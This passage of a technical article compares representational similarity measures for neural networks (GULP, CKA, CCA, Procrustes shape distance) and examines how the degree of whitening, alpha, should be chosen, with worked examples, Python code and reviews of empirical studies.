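        c = np.sum((P @ U) * (Q @ Vt.T))
        c /= np.linalg.norm(P) * np.linalg.norm(Q)
        result.append(np.degrees(np.arccos(np.clip(c, -1, 1))))
    return result

order = np.random.default_rng(0).permutation(len(X))
new, pool = order[:2000], order[2000:]
for alpha in [0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1]:
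    for m in [500, 1000, 2000, 4000, 8000]:
        fit = pool[:m]
        print(alpha, m, angles(X[fit], Y[fit], X[new], Y[new], alpha))
```

The subset sizes assume 10,000 inputs. The random order matters because data sets often list their images by class, and the example in netrep's guide splits the rows in their existing order. Splitting class-ordered rows this way could mean fitting only on cats and scoring only on trucks.

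With enough inputs, the training angle stops rising, the held-out angle stops falling, and the two nearly agree. But the error can still be significant when the curve looks nearly flat. If the error shrinks as 1/√m, doubling the inputs removes only 29 percent of it, and the remaining error is 2.4 times the observed change. So if the cosine falls by 0.02 between 4,000 and 8,000 inputs, it may still be about 0.05 too high.

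Repeating the calculation on different subsets of the same size does not reveal this error. The plug-in estimate has low variance, so the estimates from different subsets can be nearly equal and all be wrong by about the same amount.

For convolutional layers, the number of rows overstates the amount of data. An 8-by-8 grid supplies 64 rows per image, but neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of the image, so the rows are far from independent. Subsets and splits should therefore keep all positions from an image together.

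## What the amount of whitening implies for linear decoders

A linear decoder is a weighted sum of a layer's activations that estimates some quantity, such as whether a picture shows day or night. Researchers fit decoders to find out what a later layer or brain region could easily extract from a representation. Under the ridge rule, alpha sets how heavily a decoder is penalized for using a direction in which the activations vary little.

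In network A, the second neuron responds with 0.5 by day and −0.5 by night. Suppose a decoder should output 1 for day and −1 for night. Ordinary least squares gives this neuron a weight of 2 and matches the target exactly. If the neuron's responses were a hundred times smaller, the weight would be 200 and the match still exact. With no penalty on its weights, a decoder can amplify a low-variance direction freely, as CCA does.

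Ridge regression adds a penalty to the mean squared error, equal to lambda times the sum of the squared weights. At lambda = 0.25, a weight of 2 removes the error but adds a penalty of 1, so the total is no better than with no decoder. The best weight is 1, which makes the output half the target. The cat-or-truck neuron has larger responses, so its decoder needs less weight, and the same penalty leaves the output at 0.9 of the target. If the day-or-night neuron's responses were a hundred times smaller, the output would be 0.0001 of the target.

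In general, a ridge decoder recovers this fraction of a target that lies along a direction with singular value s:

g = s² / (s² + m·lambda)

The ridge rule contains the same expression, with k = alpha/(1 − alpha) in place of m·lambda. With four images, lambda = 0.25 therefore corresponds to alpha = 0.5. The matching decoder recovers a direction at half strength when that direction's squared singular value equals k.

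### GULP

*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) uses such decoders to define a distance between networks. The name stands for "GULP is Uniform Linear Probing". A task is any assignment of a number to each input, with a mean square of at most 1. For each task, a ridge decoder is fitted to each network, with the same lambda for both. The GULP distance is the largest root mean squared difference between the two decoders' predictions over all tasks.

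At lambda = 0.25, telling day from night is a task on which the decoders for A and B differ most. A's decoder outputs 0.5 or −0.5, while B's outputs 0 because B has no information about whether it is day or night. The largest gap is therefore 0.5.

Their formula for the distance uses only covariances. Let Cx = X'X/m, Cy = Y'Y/m and Cxy = X'Y/m, and let Rx = (Cx + lambda·I)^(−1), with Ry likewise. Then

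d² = trace(Rx Cx Rx Cx) + trace(Ry Cy Ry Cy) − 2 trace(Rx Cxy Ry Cxy')

For A and B, the first two terms are each 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06 and the last trace is 0.81, so d² is 0.5 and d is 0.71. This distance is larger than the gap of 0.5 just found because the formula does not compute the largest gap.

To see why, write the predictions for a task z as Kx z, where

Kx = X (X'X + m·lambda·I)^(−1) X'

The difference between the networks' predictions is (Kx − Ky)z. The largest difference over all tasks of a given size depends on the largest singular value of Kx − Ky, but the formula gives the Frobenius norm, which combines all the singular values. The error comes from a proof in the appendix to *GULP*, which swaps a maximum over tasks with an average over inputs and so allows a different worst task for each input.

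The formula is thus an upper bound on the largest gap. A small value guarantees similar predictions on every task, but a large value may overstate the difference. For two unrelated layers of 512 neurons at lambda = 0, Kx − Ky has 1,024 singular values of 1, so the formula gives 32, while the largest gap is 1. In the rest of this section, GULP refers to the formula, since that is what the experiments computed.

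### From no penalty to a very large one

At lambda = 0, every direction has g = 1. For two networks with n neurons each, the squared GULP distance is then 2n(1 − r), where r is the mean squared canonical correlation. This is a form of CCA, though the shape metric uses the mean of the unsquared correlations.

As lambda grows, all the decoders' outputs shrink towards zero, and so does the distance between any two networks. Multiplying the distance by lambda cancels the shrinkage and leaves the Euclidean distance between XX'/m and YY'/m. Dividing the inner product of Kx and Ky by their norms instead gives CKA in the limit. *Uniform Kernel Prober* (Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur, 2025) also notes this. Neither limit is Procrustes distance. For A and B, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99, while the Procrustes cosine is 0.9. They differ because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance.

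GULP obeys the triangle inequality at every lambda, including zero, because it is the Euclidean distance between Kx and Ky. The largest gap obeys it too, because the largest singular value is also a norm. For lambda above zero, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that GULP is zero only if a rotation or reflection turns one representation into the other, so it has none of the ridge rule's coincidental zeros. It avoids them by removing the overall scale before applying the penalty.

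It does so by scaling each representation to a total variance of 1. For A, this leaves variances of 0.9 and 0.1, and the lambda of 0.25 above becomes 0.1. At lambda = 1 in these units, no decoder can recover more than half of any target, and in a wide layer with evenly spread variance it recovers far less. That setting is already close to the CKA end. (A later passage in the paper gives the total variance as the number of neurons instead, which would make the same lambda weaker by that factor.)

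### Experiments with GULP

The main experiment used 37 pretrained image classifiers, which make 666 pairs. Boix-Adserà and colleagues computed GULP and several other distances from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They then gave 5,000 photographs random labels, fitted a ridge decoder to each network, and measured how much the predictions of each pair's decoders differed on 3,000 test photographs. For each lambda they tried, GULP with that same lambda matched the ranking of pairs by prediction gap better than any other distance they computed.

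Random labels nearly guarantee this result, so it is less impressive than it looks. Averaged over such labels, the squared gap on new inputs is proportional to the squared GULP distance, apart from sampling error.

A harder test in the appendix replaced the random labels with the ages of people in photographs. For decoders with lambda = 1 or 0.000001, GULP with the matching lambda predicted the gaps far better than the other measures. For decoders with lambda = 0.01 or 0.0001, GULP at 0.01 did about as well as CKA and Procrustes distance. The best lambda was close to the decoder's own but not always equal to it. GULP did not predict the gaps well for logistic regression, a standard linear classification method, which is a substantial limit because many downstream uses of networks are classification tasks.

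Changing lambda also changed which networks looked alike in an experiment with 400 networks trained on handwritten digits. Their widths ranged from 100 to 1,000 and their depths from 1 to 10. At lambda = 0.000001, the distances mostly reflected the rank of each representation, meaning the number of directions with any variance. At 0.01, networks of the same depth grouped together, and within a depth the wider networks were more alike.

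Another experiment compared 16 copies of ResNet-18 trained from different random starts. With a large lambda, the average distance between copies fell smoothly over 50 epochs, whereas a small lambda revealed differences around epoch 25.

A small lambda also requires more data. The bound on the error of the squared distance is proportional to 1/(lambda³√m), where m is the number of inputs, so halving lambda requires 64 times as many inputs for the same guarantee. In practice, with 2,000 or more images, two independent samples gave distances within about 2 percent of each other on average. The paper concludes that the estimate has little bias, but the reference value was the same estimate computed on 10,000 images, which could share some of the bias.

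### Decoder penalties and other similarity measures

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, extended the idea to a family of penalties. Their decoder for a target z maximizes

z'Xw/m − w'Gw/2, where G = a·Cx + b·I

The first term rewards outputs that line up with the target. In the penalty, a sets how strongly large outputs are penalized, and b does the same for large weights. In a brain, these two penalties could stand for the energy a neuron uses to fire and the resources needed to maintain strong synapses. Ridge regression has a = 1 and b = lambda.

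They then average over random tasks in which each input's label has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. The average squared difference between two networks' outputs, summed over inputs, is ||Kx − Ky||², where Kx is now XG^(−1)X'/m. GULP's formula therefore gives the exact average over random tasks, but only an upper bound for the worst task.

Other penalties give other measures:

| a | b | Resulting measure |
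|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Mean squared canonical correlation |
| 1 | lambda | GULP |
| 0 | any positive constant | CKA |
| 0 | trace(Cx²)/trace(Cx) | Effective number of shared dimensions |

GULP is a distance between the outputs. The CCA and CKA rows use their average inner product, divided by the norms of Kx and Ky, and the last row uses the inner product without that division. (For the last row, the authors' own table has an extra factor of 1/m, which their derivation does not.)

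The assumption of uncorrelated labels is strong, because it makes two nearly identical photographs as likely to have opposite labels as a photograph of a cat and one of a truck. Real tasks usually give similar inputs similar labels. If every task of interest were about cats and trucks, the decoders for A and B would agree perfectly at any penalty. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams give a formula for correlated labels that weights the comparison by the covariance of the labels, but using it requires specifying that covariance.

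In their framework, a partial whitening that turns s into w corresponds to a penalty proportional to s²/w² for each squared unit of weight along that direction. For a direction with s = 0.01 at alpha = 0.5, this ratio is 0.5 under the ridge rule, 0.01 under the power rule and 0.0004 under the mixing rule. The ridge rule is the only one of the three whose penalty does not approach zero as s does, and the only one that corresponds to ordinary ridge regression.

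### Why alpha and lambda are not interchangeable

The conversion lambda = alpha/((1 − alpha)m) makes the whitening the same up to a constant factor. (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams write the ridge rule with Cx in place of X'X, so the m drops out and alpha = 0.5 corresponds to lambda = 1.) The conversion does not make the distances the same, because they use the whitened matrices differently.

Let t1, t2, ... be the singular values of Xw'Yw, as before. The shape metric aligns the two matrices with a rotation, and its cosine depends on t1 + t2 + ..., the nuclear norm. The decoders need no alignment, since rotating a network's activations does not change a ridge decoder's output. The average inner product between the decoders' outputs is proportional to t1² + t2² + ..., the squared Frobenius norm.

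For two networks with the same singular values and directions that match one to one with correlations c1, c2, ..., the two cosines are

shape cosine = (g1 c1 + g2 c2 + ...) / (g1 + g2 + ...)

decoder cosine = (g1² c1² + g2² c2² + ...) / (g1² + g2² + ...)

The decoder version squares both the weights and the correlations, so it gives small directions less influence. For A and B:

| Lambda | Matching alpha | Shape cosine | Decoder cosine | Largest gap | GULP |
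|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 2.25 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

No formula can convert GULP into the shape metric, even at a fixed amount of whitening. At full whitening, one pair of two-neuron networks could have canonical correlations of 1 and 0, and another pair could have 0.71 and 0.71. The squares sum to 1 for both pairs, so GULP is 1.41 for both, but the shape metric is 60 degrees for the first pair and 45 degrees for the second. The largest gap also differs, at 1 for the first pair and 0.71 for the second.

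This code computes all four quantities with the same whitening:

```python
import numpy as np
from numpy.linalg import norm, svd

def ridge_whiten(X, lam):
    X = X - X.mean(axis=0)
    U, s, _ = svd(X, full_matrices=False)
    return U * (s / np.sqrt(s**2 + len(X) * lam))

def compare(X, Y, lam):
    P, Q = ridge_whiten(X, lam), ridge_whiten(Y, lam)
    t = svd(P.T @ Q, compute_uv=False)
    D = P @ P.T - Q @ Q.T
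    shape = t.sum() / (norm(P) * norm(Q))
    decoder = (t**2).sum() / (norm(P.T @ P) * norm(Q.T @ Q))
    return shape, decoder, norm(D, 2), norm(D)
```

For A and B at lambda = 0.25, the output matches the second row of the table. Centring each matrix and then dividing it by ||X||/√m gives the results in GULP's units. The matrix D has a row and column for every input, so computing the last two values becomes computationally demanding beyond a few thousand inputs.

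### How Procrustes distance limits the decoding distance

Although neither distance determines the other, each limits the other. Let D now be the squared Euclidean Procrustes distance between the two whitened matrices Xw = X(mG)^(−1/2) and Yw, and let T = ||Xw||² + ||Yw||². Let N be the nuclear norm of Kx − Ky. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams prove that

D ≤ N ≤ √(2TD − D²)

The proof starts from Harvey and colleagues' 2023 result that Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between Kx and Ky. Known inequalities for such matrices then give both sides of the bound.

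The average squared decoding distance, E, is the squared Frobenius norm of Kx − Ky. It equals N²/R, where R is the effective dimensionality of Kx − Ky, calculated from its singular values. Squaring the inequality and dividing by R gives

D²/R ≤ E ≤ (2TD − D²)/R

For A and B at lambda = 0.25, D is 1, T is 2.8 and R is 2. The bounds are 0.5 and 2.3, and E equals the lower bound.

A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees a small average difference between decoders. The converse holds only when R is small. Suppose two networks have nothing in common and each spreads a total whitened variance of 1 equally over n directions. D is 2, its maximum, for any n, but E, the average squared decoding distance, is 2/n, or 0.02 with 100 directions.

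However, those two networks do not support the same tasks. Each decoder recovers only a hundredth of any target along its own directions, so the outputs are close to each other only because both are close to zero, and the decoder cosine is still 0. A small GULP distance can come from a heavy penalty as well as from shared information, so it helps to report the decoder cosine or the size of the outputs next to it.

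### Extensions since 2024

Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur replaced the linear decoder with kernel ridge regression, which can fit nonlinear functions of the activations. Their distance, the Uniform Kernel Prober, reduces to GULP when the kernel is linear. It remains a pseudometric for every positive lambda, and which representations are at distance zero depends on which transformations leave the kernel unchanged. The derivation swaps the maximum and the average, as GULP's does, so this formula is also an upper bound on the worst case.

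The new distance was tested on 50 networks trained on handwritten digits, with random labels and a Gaussian kernel. It correlated most strongly with the prediction gaps when its lambda matched the one in the regression. CCA and linear CKA did much worse, but CKA with a Gaussian kernel did about as well as the new distance. For these tasks, the choice of kernel seems to have mattered more than the choice between CKA and the new distance.

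*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) covers the other end of the range, where the decoder has a penalty on its weights only. Their distance compares XX' and YY' directly, after dividing each by the number of neurons. They prove that the squared distance has an unbiased estimator, while CKA and the squared Procrustes distance do not. The estimator accounts for random sampling of both neurons and inputs, which suits brain recordings. Its variance is at most a constant times (squared distance · e + e²), where e = 1/m + 1/nx + 1/ny, and nx and ny are the numbers of recorded neurons. The rate does not worsen when the inputs come from a more complex space, such as natural images. These guarantees apply without whitening, so they do not extend to GULP at a finite lambda or to shape metrics at any alpha.

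*Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) still uses GULP as one of its measures of dissimilarity, along with the square root of 1 − CKA. This square root is a pseudometric, although Boix-Adserà and colleagues wrote that it is not, because once XX' and YY' are each centred and scaled to norm 1, it equals the Euclidean distance between them divided by √2.

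## Evidence on whether small directions should count

The penalty on a decoder's weights gives one reason to discount small directions, but trained networks provide more direct evidence. A distance should ignore the variance of a direction if that variance is an accident of training, but not if it is similar from one training run to the next. It also matters whether small directions contain information that the network uses. The evidence suggests that variance is partly consistent between runs, which is a problem for canonical correlation analysis because it ignores variance. It also suggests that small directions contain useful information, which is a problem for Procrustes distance because it gives them little weight.

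### Consistency between training runs

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues trained two networks of the same design from different random starts and plotted the CIFAR-10 test images along the two largest principal directions of a middle layer. The two plots looked alike. Distances between images within a layer depend mostly on such large directions, and engineers already rely on these distances in tasks such as style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture.

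The two networks agreed much less on the small directions than on the large ones. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 neurons, they shared only about ten directions, which is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Full whitening gives most of the weight to the other 54 or so.

Their main test was to match layers between networks. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional network and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another. A good measure should pick the corresponding layer. They repeated the test with ten Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, trained to translate English into German. They recorded activations at four points within each of a Transformer's 12 sublayers. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

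| Measure | Convolutional | Transformer, after normalization | After rescaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
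| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

Guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time for the convolutional networks and 8 percent for the Transformers.

Sample size probably explains part of CCA's much worse performance in the convolutional column. If each position counts as a separate neuron, the first layers have 16,384 neurons, and the test used 50,000 images. Two unrelated layers of that size would have a mean canonical correlation of about 0.5 by chance. The later layers are much narrower, so they have less of this bias. One version of CCA did worse than guessing, which suggests that it was biased towards the wrong layers. In the Transformers, where all layers have the same width, CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four points.

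The test also left out Procrustes distance. Linear CKA weights directions by the square of their variance, so its success does not show how well a measure that weights them by the variance itself would do.

The two middle columns, for normalization and rescaling, offer a cleaner comparison. Between these two steps, the Transformer multiplies each neuron by its own learned constant. This does not change CCA scores, but linear CKA improves from 78.6 to 95.6 percent. The constants therefore seem to follow a pattern that recurs in the same sublayer of different networks, since arbitrary constants would make the sublayers harder to match.

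### Changes that leave the output the same

A network could have quite different constants and still give the same output if the next layer's weights compensated. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* showed this on a small network, and *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* shows it on three large image classifiers: ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. The method, called neural teleportation, multiplies each neuron's activation by its own random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusts the other weights to cancel the effect.

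The change preserves all 1,000 of the network's output scores exactly for every input, but not the variance of each neuron or the distances between images within a layer.

In the last hidden layer, the rescaling is an invertible linear map, so CCA between the original and rescaled networks must be exactly 1. The paper's numerical check used synthetic data rather than the three classifiers. The Procrustes distance, computed on 25,000 images and averaged over 50 random rescalings, was 0.30 of its maximum for ResNet-152, 0.29 for DenseNet-121 and 0.23 for GoogLeNet.

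These fractions are easier to judge as angles. The paper also reports Bures similarity, which equals the cosine of the Procrustes angle. Its values correspond to angles of 23, 22 and 17 degrees, compared with 53 to 61 degrees between different architectures. A change that doesn't affect the output can therefore produce a substantial angle, though one much smaller than the angle between architectures. Random factors closer to 1 would give smaller angles.

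Such a change preserves what the network computes now but not how it would continue to learn, so whether the change is neutral depends on what one wants to compare. Suppose we double a neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weight. The gradient for that weight is now twice as large, and each change in the weight has twice the effect on the next layer. One step of gradient descent on the weight therefore changes the neuron's contribution four times as much as before. This supports the view of Kornblith and colleagues that scale matters to training.

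Kornblith and colleagues point out that a distance invariant to both rotations and the rescaling of individual neurons cannot also depend on variance. Any invertible linear map is a rotation, followed by a rescaling along the axes, followed by another rotation, so such a distance is invariant to every invertible linear map, as CCA is. Scaling each neuron to variance 1 before computing Procrustes distance would remove the effect of teleportation, but the result would then depend on how the activations were rotated beforehand. Partial whitening keeps the invariance to rotation but only reduces the effect of rescaling.

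### A theoretical argument for CCA in the last layer

Teleportation only rescales neurons, whereas CCA is invariant to all invertible linear maps. A theorem justifies this wider invariance for the last layer of many networks.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, consider networks that assign label y to input x with a probability proportional to

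exp(f(x)·g(y))

Here f(x) is the last-layer representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for the label. Language models that predict the next word and many image classifiers have this form. Applying an invertible linear map to every f(x) and a compensating map to every g(y) leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The theorem gives the converse. Suppose two such networks have the same width and assign the same probabilities to all labels for all inputs. If the representations and the differences between label vectors of one network span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one network's last layer into the other's. Among networks that meet these conditions, identical output therefore implies a last-layer CCA distance of zero, but it does not imply a Procrustes distance of zero.

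But two separately trained networks will never have exactly the same output, and the theorem does not extend easily to networks whose outputs are merely close. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, 2025) constructed pairs of networks whose outputs are arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of difference between probability distributions, but whose representations are far from linearly related. They rearranged the clusters of inputs in one network and moved the label vectors with them. As the label vectors get longer, both networks become nearly certain of the same labels and the divergence goes to zero, but the representations stay just as different. They also found pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 that performed similarly but had dissimilar representations, apparently for a related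 reason.

The 2026 paper restores the connection with a stricter measure, the root mean squared difference between the two networks' output scores before they become probabilities. When this difference is small enough, the mean canonical correlation must be close to 1. But the guarantee weakens as the smallest eigenvalue of the output scores' covariance falls, so it is of little help if some direction of the last layer barely affects the output.

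It also guarantees little about networks that are close only in KL divergence. If no label's probability falls below tau, the squared difference in scores is at most 4 log(tau)²/tau times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, tau cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

The theorem is a good reason to consider alpha = 0 for the last layer, at least when the question is whether two networks encode the same output distribution. It does not cover earlier layers, where the next step is usually nonlinear.

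### Simple features take up more variance

Another argument for equal weighting is that a direction's variance may reflect how simple a feature is rather than how much the network uses it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024) trained networks to compute both an easy feature, a linear function of the input, and a more complex one. The easy feature took up much more of the variance in the representation.

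Networks usually learn easy features first, so some networks were also trained on the hard feature until they had mastered it, before the easy one was introduced. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. Part of its advantage seems to exist before any learning, since it could be linearly decoded from an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy.

If Procrustes distance gives a feature little weight because the feature is complex, two networks can appear similar while differing on something both were trained to compute. Networks A and B, which have a Procrustes cosine of 0.9, would be an example if the task included telling day from night.

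But equal weighting may not solve this. *Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) explains that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linear maps of one another. The feature's variance spreads over more directions, and these differ more between networks trained on the same task. Whitening gives those directions more weight but cannot make them match. CCA may therefore exaggerate the difference between two networks that compute the same feature in different ways, while Procrustes distance may understate the difference when only one of them computes the feature.

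### High scores from matching only the largest direction

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos and colleagues (2024) adjusted synthetic data step by step to raise its similarity score with brain recordings. The data reproduced the recordings' direction of largest variance first. It reproduced lower-variance directions much earlier when the score was angular Procrustes distance than when it was CKA.

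High scores, especially CKA scores, did not guarantee that the synthetic data encoded the information needed for the task in the way the recordings did. The threshold for a good score varied with both the measure and the data set.

Network A shows why the two measures behave differently. Suppose the synthetic data contain only A's cat-or-truck direction, with the correct singular value of 3. We then add A's day-or-night direction, but with a singular value of 0.1 instead of the correct 1.

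| Measure | Before | After adding the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9939 | 0.9940 |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.949 | 0.959 |
| CCA cosine, each matrix at its own width | 0.71 | 1 |

The trace raises the Procrustes cosine about eighty times as much as it raises CKA, so an optimizer gains much more by adding it when the Procrustes cosine is the objective. CCA, at the opposite extreme from CKA, scores the trace as a perfect match, although the new direction has only a hundredth of the variance it should have.

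These results are a stronger argument against CKA than against Procrustes distance. But Procrustes distance has a milder form of the same weakness, since copying only one of two directions already gives a cosine of 0.95.

### Deleting directions from a language model

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested the measures by what representations can be used for. They compared CKA, three versions of CCA and Procrustes distance. Their Procrustes distance was squared and computed between matrices of norm 1, so it ranks pairs in the same order as the angular distance at alpha = 1. Among the versions of CCA, PWCCA did far better than the two unweighted averages, so they focused on that version.

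They began with BERT, an early language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons. In five pairs of models that differed only in their random seed, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of both. A measure that ignores irrelevant differences should place layer 7 of the first model close to layer 7 of the other. PWCCA placed them farther apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the first model. CKA distinguished layer 7 of the other model from layers 4 and 10 of the first model. Procrustes distance distinguished layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

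To test for the opposite kind of error, they deleted principal directions from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and fitted a linear decoder to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable once it moved the representation farther than changing the random seed would.

| Directions deleted | Decoder accuracy | Measure that first detects the change here |
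|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | |
| About 55% | 75% | PWCCA |
| About 85% | 70% | Procrustes distance |
| 97% | 63% | CKA |

Measures that give more weight to variance did better with random seeds and worse with deletions. Procrustes distance ranked between the other two measures in both tests.

The accuracies also give a rough estimate of how much the small directions contribute. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and the full representation does 30 percentage points better. Deleting the smallest 55 percent of the directions, about 420 of them, lowers accuracy by 5 points. Keeping only the largest 3 percent, about 23 directions, leaves accuracy 13 points above guessing. On average, each of these large directions contributes nearly fifty times as much as one of the 420 smallest, but the other 97 percent together account for 17 of the 30 points.

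These numbers come from one layer and one task, and they may understate what the small directions contain, because deleting a direction doesn't hurt performance if a larger one carries the same information. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with either extreme, because each small direction matters less than a large one, but there are so many small directions that ignoring them loses a lot of information.

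Ding and colleagues turned both tests into benchmarks, with 30,480 examples in total. They took the representation with the highest accuracy as a reference, measured how far every other representation was from it, and checked whether the more distant ones also differed more in accuracy. One benchmark used all 12 layers of 10 BERT models. Others used hundreds of fine-tuned language models or 100 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. CKA and CCA did poorly where the representations differed in depth or had directions deleted, while Procrustes distance did consistently well.

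The results were less clear for accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data. Some measures predicted it in some cases, but in one set of models none did better than chance. A different seed can also change performance on unfamiliar data considerably, which weakens the original seed test because that test assumed that networks with different seeds are essentially the same. A measure that registers a difference between seeds is therefore not always wrong.

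### Separating families of vision models

More recently, in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested which measures can tell different kinds of network apart. They took 35 vision models trained on the ImageNet-1k collection of photographs and grouped them into families by architecture and training method. For each measure, they calculated d', the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarities. A higher d' means the families are more clearly separated.

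| Measure | d' |
|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching (pairs up neurons) | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Procrustes alignment separated the families about twice as well as PWCCA. Overall, measures that allow more flexible alignments separated the families less well, and the paper attributes this to their flexibility.

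The Procrustes score in this study is not quite the distance at alpha = 1. After fitting the rotation, Wu and colleagues averaged each neuron's correlation on held-out images, which gives a quiet neuron as much weight as an active one. The two CCA measures also differ from full whitening at alpha = 0, because SVCCA discards small directions first and PWCCA weights the correlations.

It is also debatable whether a good measure should separate the families. Architectures can differ in conventions that don't affect what they compute, such as how they scale activations, and a measure that picks up these conventions would do well on this test. CCA may separate the families only weakly because it misses important differences, or because the families contain much the same linearly accessible information. The paper leaves both possibilities open.

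Combining the measures with similarity network fusion gave a far higher d' of 12.42. This suggests that the measures capture different information, although the method strengthens links between close neighbours and so would tend to sharpen clusters even if they did not.

Another comparison used brain scans of four people who looked at the same 1,000 photographs. Measures with less flexible alignments were again better at telling visual regions apart. The comparison left out SVCCA and PWCCA because having so many measurement points relative to photographs made their scores too high, so the brain data don't test CCA.

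Some differences between networks may not show up however the directions are weighted. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, trained small networks to classify points on a square. Networks with small starting weights learned new features of the input, while those with large starting weights stayed close to their random start. The two kinds were nearly identical under Procrustes distance, and CCA did not recover the known differences in training regime, task and seed either. The paper's own measure, which compares how each network stretches the space around each input, did recover them. Rescaling the principal directions of the whole representation cannot reveal this stretching. The networks had only one hidden layer and a two-dimensional input, so it is not yet known how often this happens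 in larger ones.

### No tests of an intermediate alpha

Kornblith, Ding, Wu and their colleagues compared only the two ends of the scale, often using stand-ins such as PWCCA for CCA or CKA for Procrustes distance. None of their comparisons included a distance with alpha between 0 and 1.

Kornblith and colleagues showed that the canonical ridge, suitably normalized, changes from CCA with squared correlations to linear CKA as the ridge constant grows, but they did not test it. They wrote that choosing the constant by cross-validation would take a lot of computation and that the result would depend on the sample size. They also objected that regularization makes it less clear what "similarity" means.

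An intermediate alpha could score better or worse on these tests than both ends. For the three-neuron versions of A and B, for example, the ridge rule gives a larger angle at alpha = 0.5 than at either end. The most relevant evidence about intermediate settings comes from the GULP experiments, where the best penalty for predicting differences between ridge decoders was usually close to the decoders' own penalty. But GULP is a different distance, so its results do not establish which alpha would work best in a shape metric.

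## Choosing alpha and reporting the result

In the guide to netrep, Williams recommends starting at alpha = 1, the package's default. The guide gives no reason, but the advice is sound. At alpha = 1, the mixing, ridge and power rules all give the same angle, which doesn't depend on the units or on how often each image appears. The calculation doesn't invert a covariance matrix, so it doesn't amplify rounding error in directions with little variance. Setting alpha to 1 also usually requires the fewest inputs.

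The main risk at alpha = 1 is that one or two directions determine the result. If two networks share a direction that accounts for 95 percent of the variance in each, the angle between them is at most 18.2 degrees, even if they have nothing else in common. This risk is greater when the effective dimensionality is low. If it is 2 or 3 in a layer of 512 neurons, a small Procrustes distance is weak evidence that the networks match in the other 500 or so directions, and a lower alpha is worth considering.

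### Choosing by the differences to ignore

The simplest way to choose alpha is to decide which differences between networks should not matter. Alpha has to be 0 if the distance should stay the same under any invertible linear map, and alpha = 1 is the natural choice if it should stay the same only under rotations and changes of overall scale.

In their 2022 preprint, Lange and colleagues wanted to compare all the layers of a network with each other, with the input pixels and with the class labels. For their shape distances, they reduced or padded everything to 100 dimensions and set alpha to 0, because ignoring more transformations makes distances between such different layers easier to interpret.

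However, full whitening does not remove the effect of unequal width. The CIFAR-10 labels fill only nine dimensions after centring. If the empty directions are left at zero, the angle between the labels and a layer with 100 whitened directions is at least 72.5 degrees, even when a linear decoder could read every label perfectly from that layer.

This approach can only select one of the two endpoints, because no intermediate alpha corresponds to a natural set of ignored transformations. Someone who wants low-variance directions to count, but less than high-variance ones, needs another way to choose alpha.

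### Choosing by a held-out task

One can also choose the alpha that works best on data not used for fitting, but the score must have the same meaning at every alpha. The meaning of a held-out distance changes with alpha. As alpha rises, the angle between A and B falls because more of the weight moves to the direction they share, but it would rise if they shared only the second direction. Minimizing the held-out distance therefore tends to select the alpha that gives the least weight to the differences between A and B.

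An automatic search over alpha can lead to the opposite mistake, choosing the value at which the two networks look most different. The metric class in netrep follows the conventions of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, whose parameter searches keep the setting with the highest score. But netrep's score is a distance, so a higher score means the networks are less similar.

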